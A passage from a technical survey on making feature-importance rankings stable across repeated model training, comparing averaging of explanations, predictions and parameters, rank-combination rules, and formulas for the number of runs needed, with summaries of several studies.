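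$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j^* = \mathcal{E}^{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

The last term shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of cases $n$ grows. The proof assumes that the model's loss on individual cases approaches that of the best predictor and that the best predictor's loss has a finite variance.

Earlier theory treated the excess risks as negligible. Williamson and colleagues assume that the distance between the trained model and the best predictor shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Under squared loss, the excess risk is the square of this distance, so it shrinks faster than the test noise. Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible models learn so quickly. They cite theory in which the error of a large neural network with $d$ features shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. At a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With 20 features, a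 rate of $n^{-1/22}$ would require about four million times as much. Real data often has a simpler structure that makes learning faster, but Paillard and colleagues still consider the required rate unlikely.

If excess risk is the main source of error, averaging the LOCO scores of separate runs does little to reduce that error, because the average excess risk of the runs stays the same. Averaging their predictions lowers the excess risk for any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. But the importance estimate may not improve, because its error is the difference between two excess risks, and lowering both can widen that difference.

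Paillard and colleagues therefore derive a more specific result for squared error. Let each run's output have variance $v$ at a given input, and let $r$ be the correlation between the outputs of two runs. The average of $M$ outputs has variance

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\big[Mv + M(M-1)rv\big] = v\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

Averaging leaves the bias of the predictions unchanged. If the bias cancels out of the importance estimate, the error shrinks by the same factor as the variance:

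$$\psi_j^{\text{pred}}-\psi_j^* = \left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)\big(\psi_j^{\text{expl}}-\psi_j^*\big) + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is $0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37$, so prediction averaging removes 63% of this part of the error. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave 30%. With a correlation of 0.9, ten runs give a factor of 0.91, and prediction averaging has almost no advantage.

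The bias cancels only if the full and refitted models have the same squared bias, and using a single factor also requires the same correlation $r$ in both. Neither condition always holds. If leaving out the feature raises the squared bias by 0.05 and lowers the variance by 0.05, the two changes offset each other and explanation averaging has no error. Prediction averaging with a factor of 0.37 shrinks only the change in variance, which leaves an error of about 0.03. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect an improvement when variance is the main problem, but it does not guarantee one for every feature.

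### Which loss-based scores benefit

Paillard and colleagues extend the argument to SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). SAGE applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in loss from adding a feature to different sets of other features. It averages predictions over possible values of the missing features rather than refitting the model for each set. The resulting error is a weighted sum of differences between excess risks, so SAGE can also benefit from averaging predictions across models.

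Conditional feature importance behaves differently. It replaces a feature's values with new ones drawn from the feature's distribution given all the others, and records how much the loss rises. Let $\tilde X$ be the input after the replacement. With squared error, the importance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(\tilde X))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y\,(f(X)-f(\tilde X))\big].$$

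The squared outputs cancel because $\tilde X$ has the same distribution as $X$. The remaining expression is linear in $f$, so averaging explanations and averaging predictions give the same result here too, apart from sampling noise and errors in modelling the feature's distribution. Paillard and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way, and found negligible differences between the two methods in their experiments.

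Ordinary permutation importance shuffles a feature without regard to the others. If the features are independent, the shuffled data has the same distribution as the original and the same cancellation occurs. If they are correlated, shuffling creates combinations that were absent from the training data. Predictions may differ more between runs on these combinations than on real data, and the average of the runs' importance scores would then be larger than the ensemble's score. Paillard and colleagues exclude extreme cases by assuming that every combination of feature values can occur. In their tests, where feature correlations were at most 0.3, averaging predictions made them much more accurate but barely improved permutation importance.

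### Tests on known functions and real data

Paillard and colleagues used three standard test functions with known inputs. They set the number of features to 20, most of which had little or no effect on the outcome, and added as much noise as signal. The Friedman function is

$$Y = 10\sin(\pi X_1X_2)+20(X_3-0.5)^2+10X_4+5X_5+\text{noise},$$

with independent features. The G-function multiplies one factor for each feature, so the effect of a feature depends on all the others. In the Ishigami function, one feature matters only through its interaction with another. The neural networks had three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 8 units. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times and took the importance estimated from 100,000 cases as the truth.

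With 512 cases and networks trained on bootstrap samples, prediction averaging gave more accurate LOCO scores on all three functions and better separated relevant from irrelevant features. On the Friedman function, both advantages also held for SAGE and for random forests. LOCO results were similar with 100 features and wider networks. With TabICL, a model pretrained to make predictions on new tables, prediction averaging made the scores more accurate, but both methods separated the relevant features almost perfectly.

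The gain was smaller when only the random seed changed. For LOCO and SAGE, the gap between the methods was narrower with new seeds on the same data than with bootstrap samples. When only the seed varied, neural networks gained more than random forests. A researcher who wants to remove only seed noise should therefore expect less benefit than the main results suggest.

Accuracy and stability also need to be assessed separately. On the Friedman function, explanation averaging sometimes had the lower variance, but its larger bias gave it a higher total error. Even so, the rankings from prediction averaging had higher Spearman correlations across different splits of the data on all three functions. Lower variance in the scores does not guarantee a more stable ranking, because stability also depends on how far apart the features' average scores are.

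A test on breast cancer data used 572 patients and 50 genes, ten of which earlier studies had linked to the cancer's subtypes. The researchers shuffled the other 40 genes across patients so that they carried no information about subtype. LOCO with an ensemble of ten models ranked the ten known genes higher than the average of ten LOCO scores did, for both neural networks and logistic regression. The shuffling makes it clear which genes should rank highest, but the task is easier than a real search, in which uninformative genes can be correlated with informative ones.

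The largest application used the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. Paillard and colleagues predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants. They kept the 50 of 2,922 proteins with the strongest individual associations and trained ten boosted-tree models on bootstrap samples. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance in body mass index, against an average of 54% for the separate models. Prediction averaging and explanation averaging both identified well-known markers such as leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Prediction averaging also gave clear importance to two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors and have known links to obesity. With explanation averaging, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped zero.

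This application is weaker evidence about repeated runs than the simulations are. The ten models had different hyperparameters, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and maximum tree depths from 5 to 30, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from compensating for poor settings. The true importance of the proteins is also unknown, and a known biological link does not show how much a protein should add to a prediction that already uses 49 others.

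The advice in the paper's title, to aggregate models and not explanations, thus applies to LOCO and SAGE when the aim is to estimate importance in the data. For signed gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the choice makes no difference. The analysis excludes heuristic scores such as the impurity importance of random forests, and the experiments cover only tabular data. To find out how much a typical run relies on a feature, the average of the separate scores is the right quantity, because the ensemble's score measures how much the combined model relies on it.

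### Cost and storage

All three methods require $M$ training runs, and LOCO multiplies that number because it refits each run without each feature. With 20 features and ten runs, LOCO requires training 210 models, whether the researcher averages the scores or the predictions. Zhao and Williamson study a form of prediction averaging that needs less computation. They train many models on random subsets of both cases and features, then predict each case by averaging the models that did not train on it. To predict the case without a given feature, they average only the models that also trained without that feature, so they can use the same collection of models for every feature. In their simulations, the scores came closest to estimates of intrinsic importance when the type of model suited the data.

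The three methods differ more in storage. The spoken-letter network described earlier has 230,682 parameters and 617 features. Ten runs produce about 2.3 million parameters, and prediction averaging needs all of them to compute a new explanation. Explanation averaging can discard each network after computing its attributions and keep only 617 global scores per run, or 6,170 in total. Parameter averaging can add each run's weights to a running total and store a single network, but the averaged network is worth explaining only if it still predicts well.

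| | Explanation averaging | Prediction averaging | Parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost after training | $M$ explanations | One explanation, in which every prediction requires $M$ models | One explanation of one network |
| Storage | Attributions only | All $M$ models | One network |
| What the ranking describes | How much a typical run relies on each feature | The ensemble, including one in use | The averaged network, including one in use |
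| Use for questions about the data | Same as prediction averaging for signed linear attributions; often less accurate for LOCO and SAGE | Often more accurate for LOCO and SAGE | Only if the averaged network predicts well |
| Disagreement between runs | Visible in the separate scores | Visible only if the researcher also explains the separate runs | Not visible in the averaged network |

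## Averaging the explanations of separate runs

Averaging explanations requires no change to the model or the attribution method. It also works for tree ensembles, which have no weights to average position by position. But the resulting ranking depends on which runs the researcher keeps and how they scale and combine the scores.

### The procedure step by step

1. Fix everything that should not vary: the architecture, the hyperparameters, the cases to explain, the output to explain (such as the logit of one class), and any background rows or reference input.
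2. Choose whether to vary only the seed or to draw a new bootstrap sample for each run as well. With bootstrap samples, the explained cases should come from a separate test set, because otherwise some runs will have trained on a given case and others will not.
3. Set a rule for discarding failed runs before looking at any explanations. A run might count as failed, for example, if its loss becomes infinite or if it predicts a validation set no better than a constant would.
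4. Train $M$ runs and compute the attributions of each one. The right $M$ depends mainly on how close together the features' scores are.
5. Normalise the scores if their scale differs between runs.
6. Combine the runs' scores for each feature and sort the features by the result.
7. Report the final ranking together with the number of failed runs and the spread of each feature's scores.

Normalising matters most for attributions of logits. Two classifiers can rank the features in the same order even though one has logits, and therefore attributions, twice as large. In a plain average, the run with the larger logits counts twice as much. The usual remedy is to divide each run's scores by their total. If $\Phi_j^{(m)}$ is the global score of feature $j$ in run $m$, the normalised score is

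$$\tilde\Phi_j^{(m)} = \frac{\Phi_j^{(m)}}{\sum_k \Phi_k^{(m)}} .$$

Normalising each run's scores before averaging keeps the order of the features within each run. However, the average no longer equals the explanation of the ensemble, in which runs with larger outputs have more influence. Scores that already share a scale, such as Shapley values of a predicted price or probability, need no normalising. One way to normalise is to divide by the largest score so that the top feature always gets 100, but then random variation in the top feature changes all the other scores.

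### Five ways to combine the scores

Suppose five runs score four features as follows, with each run's scores adding up to 100. The trimmed mean drops each feature's highest and lowest scores and averages the other three.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean score | Mean rank | First places | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 88 | 28.2 | 3.0 | 1 | 12 | 14.3 |
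| B | 61 | 35 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 25.2 | 2.8 | 2 | 18 | 20.7 |
| C | 14 | 30 | 45 | 22 | 5 | 23.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 22 | 22.0 |
| D | 13 | 25 | 35 | 40 | 4 | 23.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 25 | 24.3 |

Feature A has the highest mean score, and C has the best mean rank. B wins a majority vote because it ranks first in more runs than any other feature. D has the highest median and trimmed mean.

A's mean is high because of run 5. Without that run, its mean falls to 13.3, the lowest of the four, and B ranks first with 30.8. A researcher who looks at this table before deciding whether run 5 failed is in effect choosing which one ranks first. Researchers therefore have to set the rule for failed runs before they see the table.

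The mean score estimates the expected attribution over repeated training, and it is the only one of these rules that always matches the ensemble's explanation when the attribution is linear. The median describes a typical run. If a feature dominates in one run out of five and hardly matters in the rest, its mean is high and its median is low, and both describe the runs correctly. The median is less precise when there are no extreme runs. For normally distributed scores and many runs, its variance is about 1.57 times that of the mean. The trimmed mean is a compromise between the two.

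Mean rank ignores the size of the differences. C comes second in run 1 with a score of 14 to B's 61, and second in run 2 with 30 to the leader's 35, and both count the same. Using ranks removes the need to normalise, but it lets the order of nearly irrelevant features affect the result. Majority voting discards even more information, so B wins with two votes out of five despite coming last in the other three runs. Voting on which features belong in the top ten is more useful when the goal is a shortlist, but features near the cutoff can still move in and out.

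The mean score is a sensible default, with the median as a check. If the two rank the features differently, a few runs are probably skewing the mean, and the scores from each run will show which ones.

*Robust Random Forest-Based All-Relevant Feature Ranks for Trustworthy AI* (Pfeifer, Holzinger and Schimek, 2022) compared rules for combining feature rankings on synthetic data with 20 relevant and 480 irrelevant features. Three feature-selection algorithms based on random forests each ran 20 times on the same quarter of the data. With 100 trees per forest, the median run of the Boruta algorithm found 50% of the relevant features. Combining the runs by mean rank raised this to 79%, and combining them by median or geometric mean rank raised it to 84%. With the VITA algorithm, the median run found 39%, and all three rules raised this to 63%.

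Combining the runs did not help the third algorithm, regularised random forests, and some rules made it worse. Its median run found 47% of the relevant features, as did the median and geometric mean of the ranks. Mean rank found 37%, and summing the squared ranks found 26%. This algorithm avoids features that add little to those already in use, so it may leave a relevant feature out of some runs. The feature then gets a very poor rank in those runs, which greatly worsens its mean rank and its sum of squared ranks. With 1,000 trees, all the rules gave the same result for each algorithm. The test used only one dataset, and the difference between 79% and 84% is a single feature.

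### Whether averaged rankings agree better than single ones

*Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (De Oña and Garrido, 2014) is an early study of explanation averaging. It analysed a survey of 858 bus passengers in Granada, who had rated 12 aspects of the service and its overall quality. The researchers trained very small networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 30 units, 50 networks for each size and 1,500 in total. Networks with six hidden units had the lowest average error. The researchers applied four attribution methods to all 50 networks of that size and averaged each method's scores across the networks.

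The single networks disagreed widely. With a method that averages gradients over the training cases, any of the 12 aspects could score anywhere from 0% to 100% in relative importance. After averaging, all four methods ranked frequency first, speed second and information third. Spearman correlations between the four averaged rankings, calculated from the published ranks, range from 0.90 to 0.98. The scores themselves agreed less well. With frequency set to 100, cleanliness scored between 3 and 44, depending on the method.

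All four methods explained a single set of 50 networks, so their rankings could agree even if another 50 networks would have produced a different order. This was therefore not a direct test of stability.

In 2021, Black and colleagues built separate ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks, averaged the gradients within each ensemble, and compared the averages directly. On five tabular datasets, they drew 24 ensembles of each size from 500 trained networks and compared all 276 pairs. On two image datasets, they drew 10 ensembles of each size from 200 networks. These pools were large enough to fill the ensembles of 20 without using any network twice.

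Over all the datasets combined, averaging roughly doubled agreement on the main measures, and agreement kept rising as the ensembles grew. Single networks often agreed little. On a dataset of brain recordings from people with epilepsy, they shared only 12% of their top five features, even less than on German Credit. The networks for both datasets had three hidden layers.

The image networks were deeper. For photographs of clothing, Black and colleagues used a convolutional network modelled on LeNet, an early design for recognising digits. For microscope images of colorectal tissue, they used a modified ResNet50, a design with 50 layers. They compared the explanations with the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. Two single clothing networks' explanations of the same photograph scored 0.25, lower than the 0.50 for one network's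 explanations of two different photographs. The tissue networks' explanations scored higher, at 0.82, probably because the networks all started from the same pretrained weights.

Averaging made the explanations of both kinds of image network more similar, and larger ensembles agreed more closely. The researchers reported these gains only in charts, so their exact size is unclear, but the tissue networks' score could rise by at most 0.18. The results show that explanation averaging can work for deep networks. It does not combine weights from different runs, so it avoids the problems that depth causes for parameter averaging.

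A simple model explains why averaging helps most when single runs agree least. Suppose that each run's scores consist of a pattern common to all runs plus independent noise. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the common pattern across features, and $s^2$ the variance of the noise. The expected correlation between two runs is then roughly $a_1 = \tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$. Averaging $M$ runs divides the noise variance by $M$, so the correlation between two independent averages is roughly

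$$a_M = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2/M} = \frac{M a_1}{1+(M-1)\,a_1} .$$

Single networks trained on German Credit had a correlation of 0.28. The formula predicts 0.66 with 5 networks and 0.89 with 20. On Adult, the correlation was already 0.93 and could hardly improve. Black and colleagues say that similarity increases linearly with the number of networks, but the formula shows that the increase has to level off.

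Black and colleagues also tested selective ensembles, which give no prediction when the vote between the two leading classes is too close. At the usual 5% significance level, five networks can never give a prediction, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. With ten networks split between two classes, the vote must be at least nine to one. Selective ensembles further increased the agreement between explanations, especially on German Credit, where ten networks gave no prediction for 29% of the applicants. Part of this gain comes from leaving out applicants for whom the networks' predictions differ, so a global ranking from a selective ensemble would describe only the easier cases.

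### Training the runs to agree

Averaging leaves each run as it is. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, instead trained ten networks together so that their explanations would become more alike. Each network had its own seed or its own order of training data. Another small network, the discriminator $D$, learned to identify which network a SHAP explanation came from. The ten networks minimised

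$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Big[L\big(f_i(x),y\big)-\beta\,L\big(D(E_i(x)),i\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, $E_i(x)$ is the explanation of network $i$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The second term lowers the total when the discriminator makes mistakes, so the networks learn to produce explanations that are hard to tell apart. The discriminator trained in alternate passes through the data. The final model, called an explanation ensemble, averages the ten outputs, so this is prediction averaging with joint training rather than an average of separate runs.

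The researchers tested the method on six tasks with health and genetic data. They measured consistency between separately trained models with their 2021 score. It runs from 0, when a classifier can always tell the explanations apart, to 1, when it cannot tell them apart. The table also shows the consistency of single networks picked at random from the explanation ensembles. Performance is R² for the regression task and a percentage for the others.

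| Task | Consistency, ordinary single network | Consistency, one network from the ensemble | Consistency, whole ensemble | Performance, single network | Performance, whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| Diabetes, classification | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 83.1 | 72.3 |
| Diabetes, regression | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| DNA type | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
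| Biological kingdom | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 78.0 | 77.3 |

Consistency rose on every task, and generally rose further with more networks per ensemble. Averaging was essential, because joint training alone did not make the explanations reproducible. On five of the six tasks, a single network from the ensemble was less consistent than an ordinary network.

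Some of the gains are smaller than they sound. On the intensive care task, consistency rose by 315%, but only to 0.10, which means the classifier could still tell two models apart about 95% of the time, compared with 99% before. Another measure, based on the distance between the distributions of attributions, rose by only 15% on this task. Joint training can also reduce accuracy, which fell by 11 percentage points on the diabetes classification task.

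It is unclear how much joint training adds to ordinary averaging. Explanation ensembles were also more consistent than ordinary ensembles of ten networks, but the ordinary ensembles may have been a poor baseline. On the breast cancer data, the ordinary ensembles had an average accuracy of 74.8%, 17 points below single networks. Averaging ten good networks should not reduce accuracy this much, so something may have gone wrong in their training.

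### Whether the average finds the right features

Two averaged rankings can agree and still put the wrong features first. Janizek (2022) checked for this in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, using 240 datasets whose relevant features were known. This benchmark was part of EXPRESS, a framework for explaining models of gene expression, the activity levels of thousands of genes.

Each dataset had 100 features. In some datasets the features were independent, in others they included groups of five with correlations of 0.99, and in the rest they were real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Janizek generated the outcomes with four formulas, ranging from a weighted sum to a sum of rules that each depended on two features. The score measures how early the relevant features appear in a ranking. It is 0 for a random order and 1 if they all come first. Every method scored perfectly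 when the features were independent and the outcome was a weighted sum. With real gene measurements, the methods tended to score poorly, and the results varied widely between datasets.

Prediction accuracy helped to identify which type of model ranked features well, but not which run. Janizek trained 20 elastic nets, 20 neural networks and 20 boosted-tree models on bootstrap samples of each of two datasets. Across the 60 models for each dataset, a lower prediction error went with a better feature ranking, with correlations of −0.77 and −0.82. Among models of the same type, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.19, and none was statistically significant. Twenty models of each type are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives little reason to discard runs that are only slightly less accurate than the others.

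Ensembles of 20 models ranked the relevant features higher on average than single models, and their scores varied less. This held across types of data and model, and better predictions did not explain it. Ensembling also helped more than adding explicit regularisation to single models. The average cosine similarity between attributions, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, rose from 0.77 for single models to 0.98 for ensembles. The formula for averages of independent runs gives almost the same value, 0.985. Janizek suggests that chance correlations differ between models and cancel out when averaged, while the true signal remains.

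Most of this evidence comes from averaging predictions. In the main tests, Janizek averaged the outputs of the 20 models and explained the ensemble with SAGE, so the results may not apply to averaging explanations. But ensembling also improved the rankings from Integrated Gradients, which gives the same scores under either kind of averaging if the scores keep their signs.

Janizek then used explanation averaging to study which genes affect how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. The data contained 12,362 measurements on tumour cells from 285 leukaemia patients, with 15,535 features for each measurement. Janizek trained boosted-tree models with different random subsampling until their averaged Shapley values stopped changing, which took 100 models.

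Genes that control how blood cells mature were prominent in the results. One of them, MEIS1, was already linked to leukaemia. Data on leukaemia cell lines from a separate project also supported a role for cell maturity. These findings make the ranking more plausible but do not show that averaging was necessary, because a single model might have pointed to the same biology.

### Keeping only the runs that predict correctly

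*Stabilizing machine learning for reproducible and explainable results* (Vos, van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method, from James Cook University, that filters the runs before combining them. The method leaves out one person at a time and trains a random forest on everyone else, up to 400 times with new seeds. It records feature importance only from forests that predict the left-out person correctly. It combines these records for each person and then for the whole dataset, favouring the feature sets that occur most often.

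The combined ranking stabilised within 256 trials on a breast cancer dataset of 683 people and within 400 trials on a diabetes dataset of 351. The researchers also analysed data from 48 people, 14 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. Four of the top five features in the combined ranking were among those with the smallest p-values in an earlier study. With a single forest, the top five depended on the validation method and included fewer of these features.

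Two separate sets of trials that give the same ranking are stronger evidence of stability than a single ranking that settles as trials accumulate. After 256 trials, one more has little effect on the total, so the ranking may stop changing even though a new set of trials would order some features differently. Black and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing separate ensembles.

The filter is also questionable. It requires knowing the correct answer for the left-out person, so a doctor could not apply it to a new patient who has not been diagnosed. If most forests misclassify someone, that person's ranking comes from the few forests that happened to classify them correctly. This differs from discarding runs that failed to train, because a forest can be accurate in general and still misclassify one person.

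The rankings for individuals also need careful interpretation, because Vos and colleagues used the importance scores built into random forests, which describe the whole forest rather than its prediction for one person. Two people's rankings can differ simply because their forests had slightly different training data and random seeds, and because the filter kept different forests. In the Alzheimer's data, every individual ranking matched the group ranking.

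Without the filter, growing a larger forest would give much the same result. A random forest's built-in importance is typically an average over its trees, so averaging 400 forests of 500 trees on the same data is equivalent to growing one forest of 200,000 trees.

The published run times are also hard to reconcile with the description of the method. For the breast cancer data, 400 trials for each of 683 people would require 273,200 forests. Vos and colleagues report that their method took 7.2 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary leave-one-out validation, which needs only 683 forests. The 7.2 minutes probably covers far fewer trials than the full procedure requires.

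### Mixing attribution methods

Averaging one method's attributions over more runs reduces noise and brings the average closer to the expected attribution. Averaging across methods changes what the average measures, because it combines different quantities, such as gradients and Shapley values. It is therefore clearer to average the runs separately for each method and then compare the rankings, as de Oña and Garrido did.

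In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested how well mixtures of attribution methods work. They explained two deep image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, with ten methods and combined the results to find the 20 most important patches of each image. They then hid these patches and measured how much the classifier's performance fell, using a score that is lower when the fall is greater.

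For ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs, the best single method scored 0.34, where lower is better. A plain average of all ten methods scored 0.37, and four voting rules scored between 0.35 and 0.39. Combining the best method with weaker ones can therefore produce a worse explanation than using the best method alone.

The voting rules did better when the researchers used only some of the explanations. In theory, these rules work well if rankings become exponentially less likely the further they are from the true ranking $\pi^*$:

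$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)} ,$$

where $d$ is the distance between two rankings and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the probability falls. Xu and colleagues combined the smallest number of top explanations that fitted this pattern, using the combined ranking in place of the unknown true one. The scores improved to between 0.30 and 0.32. On a related measure, based on how often the predicted class changed, the best single method stayed ahead, with 0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43. The published results do not include plain averaging of the selected explanations, so the improvement may come from leaving out poor explanations rather than from the voting rules.

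Xu and colleagues also combined explanations from separately trained models. They trained each model on a non-overlapping part of the data and explained the models with different attribution methods. The combined explanations were about as good as those from models trained on the same data. This suggests that sharing training data does little harm when combining explanations, but the experiment varied both the methods and the models, so it does not isolate the effect of retraining.

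## How many runs to average

In explanation averaging, the variance of the mean determines how many runs are needed to separate two features. Features with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks from one average to another, even when each average covers dozens of runs.

### The chance of misordering two features

Let $D_m$ be feature A's score minus feature B's score in run $m$. Over repeated runs, this difference has a mean, the gap $\Delta$, and a standard deviation, the noise $\sigma$. Suppose that $\Delta$ is positive, so A is the more important feature on average. The variances of independent runs add up, and dividing the sum by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$:

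$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\operatorname{Var}(D_m) = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The average puts the features in the wrong order when $\bar D$ is negative. If $\bar D$ is roughly normal, as means of independent values tend to be, the probability of this is

$$q_M = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{M}\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Caraker and colleagues give this formula and solve it for the number of runs that keeps the probability at or below a chosen level $\delta$:

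$$M \ge \left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

For a 5% chance of error, $z$ is 1.645 and $M$ must be at least $2.71\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$. A pair with $\Delta/\sigma = 0.35$ needs 23 runs, and a pair with $\Delta/\sigma = 0.15$ needs about 120. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed, and lowering the chance of error from 5% to 1% doubles it.

The noise $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two features' scores, which can't be calculated from their separate error bars alone. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.03. If one tends to rise when the other falls, with a correlation of −0.8, the standard deviation is 0.09, and the pair needs nine times as many runs for the same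 gap. Scores of near-copies are often negatively correlated, because a model that relies more on one copy relies less on the other.

The misordering probability $q_M$ is not the same as the flip rate. Two independent averages order the pair differently with probability $2q_M(1-q_M)$. For small errors this is almost twice the misordering probability:

| Runs averaged | Wrong order, $\Delta/\sigma = 0.35$ | Two averages disagree, $\Delta/\sigma = 0.35$ | Wrong order, $\Delta/\sigma = 0.15$ | Two averages disagree, $\Delta/\sigma = 0.15$ |
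|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 46% | 44% | 49% |
| 5 | 22% | 34% | 37% | 47% |
| 10 | 13% | 23% | 32% | 43% |
| 25 | 4% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| 50 | 1% | 1% | 14% | 25% |
| 120 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

A researcher who wants a 5% flip rate, rather than a 5% misordering probability, needs about 31 runs for the first pair and 169 for the second.

Caraker and colleagues use "flip rate" for both the probability that two averages disagree and the probability that a single average misorders two features, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, the bills for two neighbouring months still had a flip rate of 16% with 25 runs. Reducing the misordering probability to 5% would take about 37 runs if the 16% is how often two averages disagree, but about 68 if it is how often a single average is wrong.

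### How well the formula fits

Caraker and colleagues compared the formula for a single run with observed flip rates for 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. For pairs with $\Delta/\sigma$ between 0.5 and 1, the formula predicted a flip rate of 22.7%, and the observed rate was 22.9%. Below 0.5, it predicted 40%, but the observed rate was only 18%. Features that score exactly zero in many runs may explain part of this difference, because they tie instead of swapping places. The formula may therefore overestimate the number of runs needed for the closest pairs, which made up about half of the sample.

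The normal approximation seems reasonable for boosted trees. On the breast cancer data, a standard test showed no clear departure from normality for 412 of 435 feature pairs. The approximation is riskier for a Lasso model, which may give a feature a large weight in one run and none in the next. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance and limits the misordering probability to at most $1/(1+M\Delta^2/\sigma^2)$. With this bound, a pair with $\Delta/\sigma = 0.35$ needs about 155 runs instead of 23.

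The formula also assumes that the runs are independent draws from one training procedure, and $M$ counts only the runs in the average. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a method that trains 200 boosted-tree models with random hyperparameters, discards the less accurate ones, picks at most 30 that use the features in different ways, and averages their Shapley values. On the breast cancer data, this method had a stability score of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for averaging over seeds and 0.38 for the single best model. Choosing the single best of 200 models scored only 0.34, so extra training did not improve stability when the researchers kept just one model. On synthetic data with correlations of 0.9, both kinds of averaging scored about 0.98.

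The formula does not directly apply to the 30 selected models, because they have different hyperparameters and were chosen to be unlike one another. Measuring the stability of such a method requires repeating the whole procedure, including the 200 training runs.

### Ordering a whole list

A complete ranking is correct only if every pair of features is in the right order. Only neighbouring pairs need checking, because if each feature scores higher than the next one down, all the other pairs are also right. With 20 features there are 19 neighbouring pairs, and the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong.

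Suppose the features are evenly spaced, with $\Delta/\sigma = 0.35$ for neighbours and the same noise for every pair. With 25 runs, each neighbouring pair has a 4% chance of being in the wrong order, so the ranking contains 0.76 such errors on average. Keeping the chance of any error at or below 5% requires an error probability of about 0.26% per pair. This raises $z$ from 1.645 to 2.79 and the number of runs from 23 to 64. Slightly fewer runs may be enough, because adding the probabilities counts some combinations of errors more than once.

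Identifying the top five features, without ordering them, is much easier. The only close pair that matters is the fifth and sixth features, because the next closest pairs separated by the cutoff are twice as far apart. In this example, 23 runs are enough, the same number as for one pair.

Real scores are unevenly spaced, so the closest neighbours usually determine how many runs a complete ranking needs. If one of the 19 gaps has $\Delta/\sigma = 0.15$, ordering that pair with 5% error takes about 120 runs, however large the other gaps are. When two features have the same expected score, as interchangeable features do, no number of runs can order them reliably. It therefore makes sense to report very close features as tied instead of adding runs until they separate.

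### Choosing the number from a pilot

The gap and the noise are unknown before training. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating both from five pilot runs, but five are too few to calculate $M$, because the resulting estimate of $\Delta/\sigma$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. A pair with a true ratio of 0.35 could easily appear to have a ratio of 0.8, in which case five runs would seem to be enough, or could just as easily appear in the opposite order.

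It is more reliable to choose the smallest gap that matters, $\Delta_0$, in advance and estimate only $\sigma$ from the pilot. Suppose scores are percentages of the total and a researcher treats features less than two points apart as tied. If the difference between two features has a standard deviation of six points across runs, the formula gives $2.71 \times (6/2)^2$, which rounds up to 25 runs.

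The estimate of $\sigma$ is uncertain too. With five pilot runs, its 95% confidence interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 20, the interval narrows to 0.76 to 1.46 times. Because $M$ depends on the square of $\sigma$, the required number of runs in the example would then lie between 15 and 52. The researcher can include the pilot runs in the final average, because choosing $M$ only from their spread does not favour either order.

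### What more seeds cannot remove

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise that comes from the seed but not the noise that comes from the data. Let $s_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation of the difference between two features' scores due to the seed, and $s_{\text{data}}$ the standard deviation due to the data. Across repeated studies, each with new data and $M$ new seeds, the total standard deviation is

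$$s_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{s_{\text{data}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{seed}}^2}{M}} .$$

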